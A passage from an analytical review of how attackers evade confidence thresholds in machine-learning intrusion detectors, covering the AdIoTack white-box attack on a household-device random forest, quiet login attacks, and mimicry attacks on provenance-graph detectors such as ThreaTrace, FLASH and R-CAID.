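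Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this is the usual behaviour of a large family of networks. A ReLU is a unit that passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from such units divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region its raw numbers change along straight lines. If an input *x* is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the class with the steepest line pulls ahead of the rest:

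$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \max_k \frac{e^{z_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical slopes in the same region, which Hein and colleagues consider almost certain to be true of a normally trained network. It holds for almost every direction and requires inputs that can grow without limit. Unlike pixel values, which have a fixed maximum, packet counts can keep growing at least until the network connection is full, unless the operator caps them before they reach the classifier.

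The theorem also does not determine which class gets the high score. If flooding a light bulb with traffic drives the score for "camera" towards 1, the wrong label raises an alarm. The threshold fails only when the expected device's raw number grows fastest.

Hein and colleagues measured how far an input has to move by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three others. Many of the resulting images had pixel values outside the permitted range. After the researchers brought those values back into range, at least 98.7% of the images still scored above 95%, so a fixed maximum did not protect these networks in practice.

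Dividing all the raw numbers by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, does not help either. The input only has to be further from the training data before the score approaches 1. Hein and colleagues also proved that in another type of classifier, the radial basis function network, the scores become nearly equal for every class far from the training data, because the raw numbers fade with distance from the training examples. With nine devices, each score would be about 0.11, well below any of AdIoTack's thresholds.

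### Varied classes tolerate more dissent

Even an attack that lowers a device's score goes undetected if the score stays above the threshold. The more a device's normal scores vary, the more votes it can lose without raising an alarm. With AdIoTack's thresholds, the Belkin switch can lose 18 votes out of 100 from its average score, but the Hue bulb can lose only one. An attack that lowers each device's score by ten votes from its average would therefore raise an alarm for the bulb but not for the switch.

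A device's scores can vary because it has several functions or because some of its activity resembles another device's. Neither is a sign of an attack, so a threshold that avoids constant false alarms has to allow for both. Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in photographs that show several things at once, such as objects from two known classes. The classifier's label for such an image is rightly uncertain, even though the image is familiar. The researchers compared these images with unfamiliar ones using the AUC, the same pairwise comparison that Hendrycks and Gimpel had used. The AUC was only about 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, so a threshold low enough to accept the ambiguous images would also accept many unfamiliar ones.

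Varied normal behaviour can also make an attack look less unusual. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five host-based detectors that learn from provenance graphs, which record how programs, files and connections on a computer act on one another. When trained on data from a simple test machine, the detectors separated an attack on that machine from normal activity with an average AUC of 0.87. The average for the same attack fell to 0.60 when they were trained on data from a real user's computer. The researchers attribute the drop to the user's more varied activity, which included network connections and file downloads that the attacker also made. However, the change of computer may account for part of the drop, and one of the five detectors improved slightly.

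### Quiet attacks overlap with normal behaviour

Some attacks differ so little from normal behaviour that their scores fall among the normal ones. Sivanathan's low-intensity attack on a light bulb was one. Even a detector that measures distance from normal behaviour may miss such attacks.

Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2026) compared loud and quiet attacks in *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data*, using 30 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The records covered 1,231 users and about 16 million logins. They summarised each user's day in numbers such as how many logins failed, how many computers the user had not visited before, and how the day compared with the user's previous two weeks and with similar users. An isolation forest then scored each day. This method splits the data at random and gives a high anomaly score to points that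 separate from the rest after few splits, so here a high score is a warning.

The real attack data had no categories, so the researchers added five kinds of simulated activity to ordinary days, with 40 test cases of each. Misconfiguration is a fault rather than an attack, but they included it because it also produces unusual logins. The last column, calculated from the AUC, illustrates the share of cases that a threshold would catch at a false positive rate of 1% if normal and malicious scores both followed bell-shaped curves of equal width.

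| Simulated activity | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | 0.99 | 83% |
| Brute force (repeated password guessing) | 0.97 | 62% |
| Reconnaissance (exploring many computers) | 0.97 | 60% |
| Credential use (a few successful logins from unfamiliar computers) | 0.70 | 6% |
| Low-and-slow access (occasional logins spread out to avoid notice) | 0.64 | 3% |

The exact figures depend on how each attack was simulated, but the difference between loud and quiet attacks is large, and moving the threshold would not remove it. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an operator would have to accept false alarms on about 31% of normal days to catch half of the low-and-slow cases.

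Ghantasala and colleagues also tested the detector on a real exercise in which a "red team" of security staff attacked the laboratory's network. Its AUC was 0.73, slightly below the 0.76 of a simple rule that ranked days by the number of new computers visited. With a threshold meant to produce ten alerts a day, the detector caught 7 of the 60 days with red-team activity. The researchers note that summarising a whole day mixes a few malicious logins with many ordinary ones.

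Their system has a second stage with thresholds closer to those in AdIoTack. A classifier assigns flagged activity to one of the five attack categories or to a class called "expected", for unusual but harmless activity. Each class has a confidence threshold, and the system rejects predictions below it so that an expert can examine them. The researchers set each threshold so that at least 90% of the accepted predictions for that class would be correct on held-out validation data.

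The threshold came out at zero for all five attack categories. The classifier already reached 90% accuracy without rejecting anything, so the rule did not require a higher threshold. A quantile rule would normally have produced thresholds above zero, regardless of the classifier's accuracy. The validation data also contained only categories the classifier knew, so its accuracy there did not show how confident it would be on a new kind of attack.

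The researchers removed one category at a time from training and then tested the classifier on it. With only the confidence test, the system rejected none of the low-and-slow cases and labelled 83% of them "expected". It also rejected none of the unseen credential use and labelled 70% of it as some other attack. Adding a test of distance from the training data raised the rejection rate for unseen reconnaissance, which was far from the known classes, from 10% to 93%. For low-and-slow access, which was close to normal, the rate rose only from 0% to 3%.

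Real attacks can also be hard to separate from normal behaviour. Xiao and colleagues tested their five detectors against two attacks on users of commercial security services. The average AUC was 0.61 for an attack that mined cryptocurrency and 0.57 for one that stole information, although individual detectors ranged from 0.39 to 0.94. The researchers note that an attacker may already be inside a computer when the detector is installed. The training data then contains some of the attacker's activity, and the detector learns to treat it as normal.

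Staying quiet restricts some attackers more than others. An attacker who wants to flood a website through a household device needs volume, so keeping within the device's normal range limits the damage. Pashamokhtari and colleagues found that low-volume attacks of this kind still passed after they had added upper limits to the trees. An attacker with a stolen password may need only one successful login, so staying quiet restricts that attacker much less.

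### Behaviour that the features do not record

A classifier receives measurements of behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. If a minute of malicious behaviour and a minute of normal behaviour produce the same measurements, any classifier will give them the same score and, wherever the threshold lies, the same label.

AdIoTack's sixteen measurements are packet and byte counts. They do not include what the packets contain, which server is at the other end or the order of events within the minute. If a camera sent its usual amount of video to a stranger's server instead of the manufacturer's, the counts for internet traffic could stay exactly the same, leaving the detector no way to detect the theft. The Los Alamos records also omit which application a user logged into and what kind of browser or program made the request, so an attack unusual only in those respects could not have affected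 the score.

A classifier can also ignore information it receives. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The pictures show how cats differ from dogs, but telling cats from aeroplanes and trucks did not require the network to use that difference. Even a distance measure based on the network's internal features separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Similarly, a forest that can identify a camera by its video traffic may give little weight to the camera's name lookups, even though an unusual lookup could be the first sign of an intrusion.

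### Misses that need no effort and misses that take a search

Many of these misses happen without any attempt to evade the detector. A thief who logs in once with a stolen password may go undetected, and so may software that steals data in a way the measurements do not record. If a device's scores vary widely, its score can also stay above the threshold by chance during a moderate disturbance.

A large attack is less likely to keep the expected label by accident. In the invented tree, a flood of packets gets a vote for "camera" only if there are three or fewer name lookups. Other trees in the forest check other quantities, and at least a share T_d of all the trees must vote for "camera". Pashamokhtari and colleagues had to search the forest for combinations of measurements that met enough of these conditions at once.

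Defenders of score thresholds can fairly argue that the thresholds will usually catch an attacker who does not search for a way past them, because an ordinary attack disturbs enough features to lower the score. Pashamokhtari and colleagues' tests support this, since the detector flagged most of the ordinary floods. *From Flows to Functions* (2025), a study of device identification, relies on a similar expectation. It reports that device types missing from the training data tend to have low similarity to the known ones, and it labels a device "unknown" when its similarity falls more than three standard deviations below the training average. However, that system measures similarity to stored device profiles, which can be low for all of them at once, so its results only indirectly support thresholds on scores that must add up to 1.

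For a forest, the reply holds when the attack moves several measurements across limits that the trees use to tell devices apart, and this changes more votes than the threshold allows. Flooding a light bulb will probably do this, because a bulb that sends thousands of packets looks more like a camera. Flooding the busiest device in the home may not, because heavy traffic already distinguishes that device from the others. The reply also assumes that the attacker leaves the other measurements alone. An attacker who can adjust them too may recover the votes lost to the flood.

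## How far was the threshold evaded on a network of household devices?

AdIoTack tested whether an attacker could add small amounts of other traffic to regain the votes lost because of a flood. The attacker succeeded for eight of the nine devices, but knew everything about the detector.

### An attacker who knows the whole model

Pashamokhtari and colleagues built AdIoTack so that network operators can run it against a detector they have trained, see which devices the detector protects badly, and repair the model before relying on it. The company CyAmast funded the work.

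The tool uses two common kinds of reflection attack, in which the attacker sends requests to a household device and gives the target's address as the return address, so the device replies to the target. One light bulb does little damage this way, but thousands of devices replying at once can overwhelm a website. SYN reflection uses the requests that open an ordinary internet connection, and SSDP reflection uses a protocol that devices use to find one another on a local network.

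The attacker also needs access to the home network, for example through an infected phone or computer. From there, the attacker can watch a device's traffic and send extra traffic that appears to come from it. The attack is white-box, meaning the attacker knows every tree in the forest, the sixteen measurements, the class thresholds and when each one-minute window begins.

*A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* describes full knowledge as generally not feasible in real attacks, but useful for assessing how vulnerable a system is. Pashamokhtari and colleagues also assumed full knowledge in order to assess vulnerability. Operators testing their own detector already have this knowledge, and a detector that withstands a fully informed attacker does not depend on keeping its design secret.

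### What counts as success

For a device of type *d*, an input *x* is a successful attack if it meets three conditions:

$$\operatorname{pred}(x)=d, \qquad \operatorname{score}(x)\ge T_d, \qquad x_f \ge f_{\min} \text{ for every } f \in F$$

*F* is the set of measurements that the attack raises, such as the number of packets sent to the internet. For each measurement *f* in *F*, *x_f* is its value in the minute in question, and *f*_min is the lowest value at which the attack reaches its intended volume. The first two conditions are the detector's rule for accepting traffic. Without the third, almost any ordinary minute would count as a success.

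The numbers must also be ones that real packets can produce. Packets have a minimum and a maximum size, so some combinations of packet count and byte count cannot occur, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can change pixels more or less freely. The researchers excluded the impossible combinations from the search.

AdIoTack also differs from earlier attacks on tree ensembles because it must get the right label with enough votes for a high score. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), for example, looked for the smallest change that would make an ensemble predict a wrong label, whatever the score.

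### Searching the forest

The search holds the intended attack volume fixed and goes through the trees one at a time, looking in each for a path to the expected label that is compatible with the paths already chosen. This produces a set of conditions on the traffic under which many trees give the expected label. The program then scores an example that meets the conditions and keeps the set only if the example passes the threshold.

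Pashamokhtari and colleagues tried this on three kinds of tree ensemble: a random forest, gradient boosting and AdaBoost, which resembles gradient boosting but gives extra weight to the examples that earlier trees got wrong. They trained all three on the same normal traffic. The test attacks sent 1,000 packets a minute, or about 17 a second. The researchers class anything above 700 a minute as high impact, although 1,000 a minute is a small load for a home internet connection.

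The search found passing conditions for all three ensembles, and fewest for the random forest. Katzir and Elovici (2018) also found random forests comparatively hard to evade. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because each ensemble's thresholds were based on its own scores, and the forest's thresholds raised the most false alarms according to the published rates. A detector that rejects more normal traffic will tend to reject more attacks, so part of the forest's advantage may come from stricter thresholds.

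The researchers used the forest for the rest of their tests. To get past it, the attacker had to add only about 2% more traffic to a SYN reflection attack and 14% more to an SSDP reflection attack. These figures are presumably averages, because the one SYN example the researchers print in full, for the Chromecast, adds about 5% or more.

The version of this work in Pashamokhtari's doctoral thesis reports at least one passing set of conditions for eight of the nine devices. The search found none for the Hue light bulb with either attack, for SSDP reflection from the Samsung camera, or for SYN reflection from the TP-Link switch.

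A failed search does not prove that a device is safe. The program never revises an earlier choice, so its result depends on the order in which it visits the trees. When the researchers shuffled the trees and ran the search again, they usually found additional sets of conditions. The results for individual devices come from 20 such shuffles, and each run took about two minutes on average.

The search by Pashamokhtari and colleagues is not exhaustive, so it can miss loopholes, although they describe white-box testing as an upper bound that reveals every loophole in a model. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) had already treated attacks on tree ensembles as a problem in integer programming, a mathematical technique that can also prove that no solution exists. An operator would need such a proof before calling the Hue bulb safe from these attacks.

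The number of sets found is also a crude measure of vulnerability. Each set covers a range of possible traffic, and one wide range may be more useful to an attacker than ten narrow ones. Some sets are unusable at a given moment, because an attacker can add traffic but cannot remove what the device has already sent. If the device has exceeded one of a set's upper limits, the attacker has to use a different set or wait for the next minute.

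This limitation appeared when the researchers replayed an hour of recorded traffic from the Amazon Echo and the Belkin switch. They altered the records to represent either a plain SYN reflection attack or one adapted to the forest. The adapted attacks scored above the thresholds, but for a few minutes of the hour no set of conditions was usable, so there was no attack to test. Most, but not all, of the plain attacks scored below the thresholds. The abstract's claim that the model detects all unadapted attacks is therefore slightly overstated.

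### Thirty-five minutes on a live network

Testing a classifier on altered records shows how it would respond to certain numbers, but not whether an attacker could produce those numbers on a working network. Pashamokhtari and colleagues therefore connected their forest to a home router and ran it on live traffic. To their knowledge, nobody had carried out an evasion attack on a real network of household devices before.

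The test used SYN reflection and lasted 35 minutes. The researchers launched no attacks for the first eight minutes, an adapted attack in every one-minute window for the next 22, and plain attacks of the same volume for the last five. They show the results for the Belkin switch, the Chromecast and the Netatmo camera.

All three devices scored below their thresholds during the plain attacks. During the adapted attacks they scored above them, except for one minute when the Chromecast's score suddenly dropped. In their March 2022 preprint, Pashamokhtari and colleagues give no reason for the drop, but in the journal version, published that September, they attribute it to a brief network disruption that lost some of their packets.

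The experiment is fairly convincing because the plain attacks had the same volume as the adapted ones, so the added traffic is the most likely reason for the difference in scores. Mixing the two kinds of attack at random would have been better than running each in a single block, but a change in the devices' own behaviour is unlikely to have affected all three at the same moment.

The success rate is less certain. The researchers put the chance of a successful attack at 95% or more, which fits the Chromecast's record of one failure in about 22 attempts. But if the true rate were 80%, 22 independent attempts would still end with at most one failure about 5% of the time.

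Three devices could not take part in the attacks. The Samsung camera's own traffic during the test already exceeded a limit the attack had to stay under. The Hue bulb and the Amazon Echo were unavailable because the attack disturbed the router's record of where each device was connected, and AdIoTack could not restore it for these two. This made little difference for the Hue bulb, because the search had found no attack to try. But the Echo had been vulnerable in the replayed traffic, so the live test does not show that the threshold protected it.

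### When the attacker's timing is off

During the main test, AdIoTack had the start times of the detector's one-minute windows. The researchers then attacked the Chromecast and the Belkin motion sensor with a clock that ran 0, 15, 30 or 45 seconds ahead of the detector's. With no shift, every attack evaded the detector. Shifting the clock made almost no difference for the Chromecast. For the motion sensor, the success rate fell to 23% at 30 seconds but was 92% at 45 seconds.

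Timing matters because the detector evaluates total traffic over one-minute windows. If the attacker starts halfway through a window, part of the flood may fall in one window and the disguising traffic in the next. Pashamokhtari and colleagues do not explain why the Chromecast was so much less sensitive. Its looser threshold may be part of the reason, since it allows 26 dissenting votes out of 100, compared with 10 for the motion sensor.

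The percentages probably come from very few attacks. Three successes out of 13 would give 23%, and 12 out of 13 would give 92%, so each figure may represent only about 13 minutes of testing.

The researchers conclude that an attacker always has some chance of getting through, whatever the timing. That is true for a single minute, but most floods last longer. If each minute of a ten-minute attack has an independent 92% chance of passing, the whole attack has a 43% chance of raising no alarm. If the chance per minute is 23%, the attack is almost certain to raise one.

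But a single alarm might not alert the operator. The more believable of the forest's two published false-alarm rates is 9% of normal minutes. If that rate is right, an attack that is detected in 8% of minutes causes no more alarms than ordinary traffic does, so the operator would have no reason to single out the attacked device.

### Do tight thresholds explain which devices resisted?

The Hue bulb is the only device for which the search found no passing set of conditions, and it has one of the two tightest thresholds. This suggests that a device is harder to attack when its threshold allows fewer dissenting votes. The table lists the devices from the tightest threshold to the loosest. "Found" means that the search found at least one passing set of conditions.

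| Device | SYN reflection | SSDP reflection | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung camera | Found | None found | Blocked by its own traffic |
| Hue bulb | None found | None found | Blocked by a network problem |
| Belkin motion sensor | Found | Found | Passed, depending on timing |
| Amazon Echo | Found | Found | Blocked by a network problem |
| TP-Link switch | None found | Found | No separate result |
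| Chromecast | Found | Found | Passed in all but one minute |
| Netatmo camera | Found | Found | Passed |
| Belkin switch | Found | Found | Passed |
| LiFX bulb | Found | Found | No separate result |

The table gives the explanation some support. Three of the four failed searches involved the two devices with the tightest thresholds. Pashamokhtari and colleagues single out the Belkin switch and the Chromecast for both attacks, apparently because the search found the most sets of conditions for them. These two devices also have the most widely spread normal scores of the nine. If the spread were irrelevant, the chance of the same two devices standing out in both ways would be 1 in 36. That is suggestive, but it is one of many patterns that someone could have noticed in so few devices.

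But the threshold cannot be the whole explanation, because each device has the same threshold for both attacks. The Samsung camera resisted SSDP reflection, but the search found SYN reflection traffic that met its threshold, even though that threshold requires all 100 trees in the forest to agree. The TP-Link switch resisted only SYN reflection, although its threshold allows 24 trees to dissent, almost as many as the Chromecast's.

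The limits inside the trees probably matter too. SYN reflection raises four of the sixteen measurements, and SSDP reflection raises two. For a given device, the trees may limit the measurements raised by one attack but not those raised by the other, which would explain why a device can resist one attack and not the other. The researchers attribute the failed searches to "tight constraints" for those devices.

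Tight limits and tight thresholds are also likely to occur together. A device with very regular traffic is easy to recognise, so its scores hardly vary, and its measurements stay within a narrow range that the trees can enclose. Nine devices are too few to separate the two effects. A better test, which Pashamokhtari and colleagues do not report, would keep the forest fixed, vary T_d for one device, and repeat the search at each value.

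They did vary the depth and number of trees in the forest. When they increased the maximum depth from 8 to 20 levels in steps of two, with 100 trees, the number of sets found for SSDP reflection fell from 37 to 33, 9, 4, 2, 1 and 0. SYN reflection showed a similar pattern. Changing the number of trees from 50 to 300, with the depth held at ten, had almost no effect.

The researchers argue that a deeper tree adds more conditions to each route, which makes it harder to find routes that are compatible across many trees. Thresholds may also have contributed, because deeper trees inflate the training scores more, which would tighten the thresholds and probably cause more false alarms. The researchers do not report a false positive rate for each depth, so the drop from 37 to 0 may have come with more false alarms.

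Adding trees has neither effect, because the threshold is a share of the votes. If the new trees are built in the same way as the old ones, about the same share of them will accept the attack.

The live test adds little to this question because the three devices in its published results have loose thresholds, and only the LiFX bulb has a looser one. The tightest threshold that AdIoTack evaded on the live network was the motion sensor's, which was also the most sensitive to timing. For the Samsung camera, the only evidence of evasion comes from the search.

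### One laboratory and one kind of harm

All these results come from nine devices in one laboratory. The same three researchers trained the detector, chose its thresholds and designed the attack. They recorded the training traffic in early 2020, so the devices and their software are now old. The method does not depend on those particular devices, but the proportion that an attacker could use might be quite different in another home.

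The experiment also covers only attacks that need volume. It counts an attack as successful only if certain measurements reach a minimum, which suits a flood but not the theft of a password or a few seconds of video. AdIoTack therefore provides no evidence about how easily such thefts could evade the detector.

Later studies have confirmed that attackers can fool tree-based detectors, but they measured how often the detectors gave the wrong label, whereas AdIoTack succeeds only if the label is still right. *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (2023) tested four tree-based classifiers trained to separate attacks from harmless traffic. On one traffic dataset, all four were over 99% accurate before the attacks, and the worst fell to 68% on altered records. On a second dataset, one classifier's accuracy fell to 26%.

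*Assessing Evasion Attacks on Tree-Based Machine Learning Models* (2025) also reports effective attacks on four kinds of tree-based model, tested on one set of recorded network traffic. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who has no direct access to the detector and tries to get malicious traffic labelled as harmless. Neither study repeats AdIoTack's test of whether an attack can keep a device's own label and a score above that device's threshold.

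In January 2023, Pashamokhtari proposed future work on attackers with partial or no knowledge of the model, which would show what real adversaries can do. Habibi Gharakheili's publication list at the University of New South Wales, which runs to late 2025, includes no later paper whose title suggests such a study or a repetition of the original. As far as is known, no other group has repeated the study either, so the 2022 success rates have not been confirmed on a second network.

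## Do detectors that classify programs and files have the same weakness?

Some host-based detectors apply AdIoTack's idea to a single computer. They use an item's activity to predict whether it is a program, a file or a network connection. The computer's records already contain the answer, so the detectors treat a failed prediction as a sign of attack. A malicious program can therefore evade detection in the same way as a flooded smart switch, by keeping the expected label with a high enough score. There is less evidence that attackers can do this on computers than on household devices, because the best-known attacks on host-based detectors targeted other kinds of score.

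### Predicting what a program is from what it does

These detectors, like the five that Xiao and colleagues tested, work on provenance graphs. Each node is a running program, a file or a network connection, and each edge between nodes is an event, such as one program starting another or writing to a file. If a browser saves a file from a website and that file then runs as a program, the graph links the website to the browser, the browser to the file and the file to the new program.

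*THREATRACE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that learns the normal role of every node in such a graph. For each node, ThreaTrace counts the incoming and outgoing events of each kind. A neural network combines these counts with information from nodes up to two steps away, then predicts the node's type. The training data contains only normal activity, and nobody has to label it by hand because the records already show which nodes are programs and which are files.

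The label "program" covers far more than any of AdIoTack's nine labels. A light bulb has a few functions, whereas programs range from clocks to web browsers. The label also fits malicious programs, so ThreaTrace catches one only if its activity is so unlike that of normal programs that the network gives it another label or no label scores clearly highest. Wang and colleagues assume that an attack will leave such a difference in the graph. They accept that some attacks do not, such as malicious code hidden inside a file, because the graph records that a program read the file but not what the file contained.

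### A limit on a ratio

ThreaTrace does not compare the classification score itself with a limit. It accepts a node *v* as normal if the predicted type is the true type and the highest probability, *p*₁, is sufficiently larger than the second highest, *p*₂:

$$\operatorname{pred}(v) = \operatorname{type}(v) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{p_1}{p_2} > R$$

Wang and colleagues used *R* = 1.5 in their main experiments. Suppose the network gives a running program a probability of 0.50 of being a program and 0.40 of being a file. The label is right, but the ratio is 1.25, so the network does not accept the node. If the probabilities were 0.60 and 0.30, the ratio would be 2 and the network would accept it.

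The ratio rule can accept quite low scores. With three types, a score just above 0.43 is enough if the two wrong types are equally likely. With ten types, a score just above 0.14 could pass, whereas AdIoTack's lowest threshold is 0.57. The rule also uses the same *R* for every type, no matter how much their normal scores differ.

Like any softmax score, the ratio depends only on differences between raw numbers, in this case the two largest:

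$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{z_1 - z_2} > 1.5 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad z_1 - z_2 > 0.405$$

Wang and colleagues introduced the ratio to make it less likely that a malicious node gets its correct label merely because the other types have lower probabilities.

### One accepting submodel is enough

A single network has difficulty learning every normal role, because some types of node are very rare and two programs may do completely different jobs. Wang and colleagues therefore train a series of networks, called submodels. They train the first on all the nodes, remove the nodes it labels correctly with a ratio above 1.5, and train the next submodel on the rest. They repeat this until no nodes are left.

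At run time, ThreaTrace accepts a node if any one of its submodels accepts it. This reduces false alarms, because an unusual but harmless program needs only the submodel that learned its role to accept it. But a malicious program also needs only one submodel to accept it. If ten submodels each had an independent 1% chance of accepting it, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. The chance would be lower if the submodels tended to agree with one another.

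Raising *R* makes each submodel stricter, but it leaves more nodes for later submodels, so the detector needs more submodels. In Wang and colleagues' tests, detection improved as *R* rose from 1.0 to 1.5, changed little up to 2.0 and then tended to get worse. They chose their settings by performance in experiments that included attacks, which is also how thresholds are set under the supervised rules.

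In the main experiments, ThreaTrace also did not alert the administrator until it had found more than two suspicious nodes, so an attacker did not need to hide every part of an attack.

### ThreaTrace's own test against an informed attacker

Wang and colleagues also tried to evade their detector. They took malicious nodes that ThreaTrace had caught and altered the event counts so that the nodes would get their true type as a label. To keep the changes small, they set a limit δ on the size of the change relative to the original counts:

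$$\frac{\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2}{\lVert x \rVert_2} < \delta$$

Here *x* is the original list of counts and *x̂* is the altered one. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of a list's squared entries, which is the list's length as a vector.

An attacker who had only the training data and imitated the most similar normal node achieved almost nothing. An attacker who knew the model did better as δ increased, raising the share of missed attacks from 0.04 to 0.07. ThreaTrace had originally missed one of the 25 attack recordings in this dataset, which is 0.04. If both figures count recordings, the attack made ThreaTrace miss less than one additional recording on average.

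The effect is small, but the attack could have been stronger. For simplicity, Wang and colleagues aimed it only at the first submodel, although acceptance by any other would also have been enough. The limit δ also most restricts programs that produce few events. At δ = 10%, a program with a single count of 25,000 could change that count by almost 2,500, while a program with a single count of ten could not change it at all. A real attacker does not have this limit and can add as many events as the attack allows.

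In another respect, the test made evasion too easy. Wang and colleagues edited recorded events instead of running altered malware on a computer. A real program can add events but cannot remove those it has already caused, and leaving out others might stop the attack from working. Each added event also changes the counts for the node at its other end, and ThreaTrace checks that node too. Some of the altered counts may therefore have been impossible to produce in a real attack. AdIoTack's live test ruled out this problem for its own attacks.

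### Mimicry attacks on other kinds of score

The idea of hiding an attack among normal events is older than provenance graphs. In 1996, Forrest and colleagues described a detector that learned the short sequences of system calls each program normally made and raised an alarm at unfamiliar ones. Wagner and Soto showed in 2002 that an attacker could make the sequences look familiar by padding malicious behaviour with system calls that had no effect. They called this a mimicry attack.

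*Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (Goyal, Han and colleagues, 2023) tested mimicry attacks on five provenance detectors. StreamSpot, Unicorn and an autoencoder measured how far a whole provenance graph was from normal graphs, while ProvDetector and Pagoda looked for unusual chains of events. All five compress a large graph into a short summary or a few scores, and the attacker controls part of that graph. If malicious fragments make up 10% of a summary, the attacker can add enough normal activity to reduce their share to 1% without removing any.

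The attacks evaded all five detectors every time without changing the malicious steps. On recordings of simple web browsing, the attacker could evade StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector by adding activity equal to between 3% and 14% of that in an average normal recording. On a more realistic recording from an exercise run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, less than 2% was enough. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors had learned looser limits there because normal activity was more varied.

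The 100% success rate comes from more than 100 attack recordings but only two different intrusions. One dataset contained a single attack repeated 100 times, and the DARPA recording supplied the other. Goyal and colleagues also tested StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector in a live demonstration on virtual machines. None raised an alarm, even when the attacker could not read the computer's logs and had to guess what normal browsing looked like.

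None of these detectors classifies individual nodes. Goyal and colleagues wrote that they knew of no provenance detector that did, although Wang and colleagues had described one, ThreaTrace, in 2021. Goyal and colleagues also suggested that node-level detectors might resist their attacks. Padding elsewhere in the graph can dilute a summary of the whole graph, but it doesn't change the malicious program's own event counts.

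### FLASH reverses the threshold

*FLASH* (Rehman, Ahmadi and Hassan, 2024) tested that suggestion on a detector that also predicts each node's type. FLASH uses more information than ThreaTrace, including program names, file paths and the order of events. It applies its threshold the opposite way, raising an alarm when it predicts the wrong type with a probability above a limit.

The table shows how one ThreaTrace submodel and FLASH would treat four predictions about a running program. The FLASH limit of 0.80 is only an example.

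| Most likely type | Second most likely | ThreaTrace submodel | FLASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.60 | File, 0.30 | Accepts | No alarm |
| Program, 0.50 | File, 0.40 | Does not accept | No alarm |
| File, 0.50 | Program, 0.40 | Does not accept | No alarm |
| File, 0.90 | Program, 0.05 | Does not accept | Alarm |

A malicious program gets past FLASH if it receives either the right label with any score or a wrong label with a low score. This rule is more permissive than ThreaTrace's, although the extra information may make the right label harder to get.

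Rehman and colleagues applied Goyal and colleagues' method by adding up to 4,000 normal edges around the attack nodes. These nodes' anomaly scores fell at first, then rose again, and stayed above the alarm limit throughout. According to Rehman and colleagues, a little normal activity makes a node look more ordinary, but a large amount gives it surroundings unlike those of any normal node.

The result supports the view that dilution works poorly against a detector that evaluates nodes one by one, but it doesn't show how FLASH would fare against an attack designed for it. A detector can withstand one attack and still be vulnerable to another. Goyal and colleagues ran a general-purpose method for deceiving graph classifiers against StreamSpot for seven days without success, while their own attacks evaded StreamSpot every time.

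### An intruder cannot change how it got in

Goyal, Wang and Bates argue in *R-CAID* (2024) that earlier detectors lose too much history. Most describe a node only by what lies within a few steps of it, so an intruder can put enough harmless activity between a malicious program and the point of entry that the program's description no longer includes the point of entry. R-CAID links each node directly to its root causes, the files or network connections where its history began, however far back they are.

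In one DARPA attack, the computer's remote-login service had a web browser and a hijacked website among its root causes. This origin is suspicious even if everything the service did afterwards looked normal. An intruder who imitates other programs once inside still cannot change how they got in.

R-CAID learns by predicting the names of programs, but it detects attacks by distance instead of a classification score. It represents each program as a point and measures how far that point is from the nearest cluster of normal programs. Goyal, Wang and Bates tested it against an attacker who knew its configuration, its training data and even the test data. On Theia, one of the DARPA recordings, the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.94. On Trace, another of the recordings, the detector still found 52% of the attacker's programs without a false alarm.

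These are good results against a very well-informed attacker, but a detector with a high AUC can still leave an analyst with many false alarms to check. R-CAID found all of the attacker's programs on Theia only at a false positive rate of 10%, which would mean 1,000 false alarms on a computer that had run 10,000 normal programs.

The argument about entry also depends on the intruder entering in an unusual way. When a thief logs in with a stolen password, the resulting activity has the same root cause as the legitimate user's, and many kinds of normal activity may start from a browser. R-CAID also assumes that the intruder cannot alter the records it uses to reconstruct the history.

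### Which attacks tested a classification score

The published attacks differ in what the targeted detector compares with its threshold and in whether they were built for that detector. Counting only successes and failures makes them look more consistent than they are.

| Detector | What it compares with a limit | Attack built for it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace | Ratio of the two highest type probabilities | Yes, but only for the first submodel | Missed attacks rose from 0.04 to 0.07 |
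| FLASH | Probability of a wrong type | No | Attack nodes stayed above the alarm limit |
| StreamSpot, Unicorn, autoencoder | Distance from normal graphs | Yes | All attacks passed |
| ProvDetector, Pagoda | How unusual chains of events are | Yes | All attacks passed |
| R-CAID | Distance from normal programs | Yes | AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.94 on Theia |

Only ThreaTrace and FLASH use classification probabilities, and only ThreaTrace's rule resembles AdIoTack's, so Goyal and colleagues' perfect success rate does not show that attackers can get past a class threshold. The two results that favour the detectors do not show that attackers cannot, because one attack ignored most of the submodels and the other was designed for different detectors. Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban similarly criticise earlier evasion methods for largely overlooking advanced detectors that judge individual nodes.

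*SoK* (2026), a survey of host-based detection, notes that small changes to commands can also evade many public detection rules written by people. It concludes that neither learned nor rule-based detection was robust by construction in the settings researchers had evaluated.

### Good rankings, few detections

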